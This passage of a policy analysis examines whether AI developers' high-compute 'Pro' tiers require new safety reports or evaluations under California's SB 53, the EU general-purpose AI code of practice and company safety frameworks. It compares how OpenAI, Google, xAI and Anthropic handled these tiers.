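Under the law, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

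A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model, but not inference. If GPT-5.4 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the two have the same training compute, and OpenAI can treat them as one frontier model, for which it published a system card on the release date.

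Critics have two ways around this. One relies on the law's definition of an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A Pro tier is a machine-based system, and its extra software could count as a substantial modification of the existing one. This argument is possible but strained, because the legislature defined frontier models by their training.

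The more promising argument concerns the developer's own safety plan. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so OpenAI's statement that it tests with "the highest-capability tier of system settings" might have become a legal obligation. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's published plan under SB 53 in March 2026, and OpenAI did not test GPT-5.4 at a setting as strong as Pro, critics could argue that it failed to follow the plan. OpenAI could answer that the clause describes an aim, and that tests with a strong scaffold met it. Outsiders can't resolve this because they don't know which settings OpenAI used in its own tests of GPT-5.4.

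The law leaves much of the meaning of "substantially modified" to developers. A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General make rules on the law's definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

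OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, nearly three months after GPT-5.4 Pro came out. OpenAI identifies it as its framework under SB 53, but it does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage is about updating reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI would update a report if it had reasonable grounds to think that its reasons for accepting a model's risks had been "materially undermined", for example by further training after the main training run, or by new uses or integrations that materially increase risk.

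Extra inference compute is not among the examples, although a Pro mode could count as a new use. OpenAI also wrote that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk profile has changed. Neither passage makes clear whether a Pro tier needs a new report. This appears to be a gap, because SB 53 specifically calls for an explanation of when modifications require disclosure.

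No regulator or watchdog appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of a breach over a Pro tier. The closest case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reported a claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own safety plan for that model. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, objected that OpenAI should have admitted the failure or changed the plan before the release. A dispute over a Pro tier would probably go the same way, since the phrase "highest-capability tier of system settings" is also ambiguous.

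### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. According to European Commission guidance, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to this small group of providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the code's drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model whose provider is covered.

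The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was published in July 2025, a month after o3-pro launched. The EU AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, so neither applied when OpenAI made its decisions on o1-pro and o3-pro. For later Pro tiers, the code is the most explicit of these texts about inference compute. Under the code, evaluators should use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities, including adjusting test-time compute and scaffolding. A company that tested a model only at a low compute setting and sold it at a much higher one would struggle to meet that standard.

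The code also lets a company rely on the results of a similar model, the principle behind OpenAI's argument for o3-pro. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can avoid independent external evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison is based on benchmark performance and characteristics such as architecture.

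A Pro tier easily meets the condition about architecture, since it runs on the same model. It is less certain to meet the condition about benchmark performance, since OpenAI advertised o3-pro as better than o3, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on the biochemistry test. A company might still show that the differences don't matter for safety, but it would need benchmark scores for the Pro tier, so it would have to run some tests even if the exemption spared it full outside testing.

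A company that tests a model may not have to publish the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish summaries of their model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI lists the same exemption among its reasons for not updating a report. European regulators could therefore receive enough information to judge a Pro tier while the public learns nothing new about it.

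### Rules keyed to training compute

Governments chose training compute as the trigger for many AI rules because it correlates with capability and a developer can estimate it before training begins. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in the compute used at deployment would undermine this approach, because a model trained with less compute than the legal threshold could perform like a larger one if its owner used enough compute on each answer.

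Suppose one model was trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and another with 1.5 × 10^26. Under SB 53, only the larger one is a frontier model. If the smaller one could match it by running 50 chains of thought per question, the law would treat two equally capable products differently. The developer could also increase the number of chains after release without changing the training compute.

OpenAI's base models may already be above the law's compute threshold. If so, the law covers them, but adding inference compute for a Pro tier doesn't clearly trigger a new report. A rule could count inference compute as well, but usage varies between requests, and customers can add more by repeating a request.

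Ord's argument is weaker against rules that depend on measured capability. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, concerns the help a novice gets, whether it comes from a larger model or a longer chain of thought. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. A capability-based rule can cover inference scaling only if the developer measures the capability at the setting that customers or attackers will use.

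Training compute also remains useful as a rough filter, because heavy inference costs money on every request. A small model that needs 50 chains to be dangerous is therefore harder to misuse on a large scale than one that is dangerous on its first attempt.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, Google published a model card specifically for its comparable product, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model, released on August 1, 2025 to subscribers of Google's most expensive plan, considers several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the card, Google reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some areas related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to reach an early alert threshold, which Google sets below its actual danger threshold.

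Google published the Deep Think card less than two months after OpenAI released o3-pro without one. It shows that a company could produce a separate card for a heavy-compute tier at launch, and that the results could be relevant to safety. But Deep Think may have differed from ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro in its training as well as its compute, because Google had developed new reinforcement learning techniques to help the model use its longer reasoning. That limits the comparison with o3-pro, since OpenAI also published new safety documents when it had trained a variant further, as with o3 Operator.

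xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did less than OpenAI at first. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 together with Grok 4 Heavy, a version that has several agents work on a problem in parallel, for $300 a month. It published no system card for either one at launch, and researchers at rival companies, including OpenAI, criticized it for that. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, several weeks after customers had begun using both versions. For o3-pro, customers could at least read about tests of the base model from the first day.

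Anthropic has mostly avoided the naming problem by offering extra reasoning as a setting on its Claude models, first as extended thinking and later as adjustable effort levels. A Claude model's system card therefore nominally covers all its settings, and readers need to know which setting Anthropic used for each test.

Anthropic's written rule for retesting was also better suited to Pro tiers than OpenAI's doubling rule. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated, even without a new model. A company that discovered how to get much better answers by running parallel chains could count that toward the six months. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI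 also promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no date or amount of progress that would require a new test.
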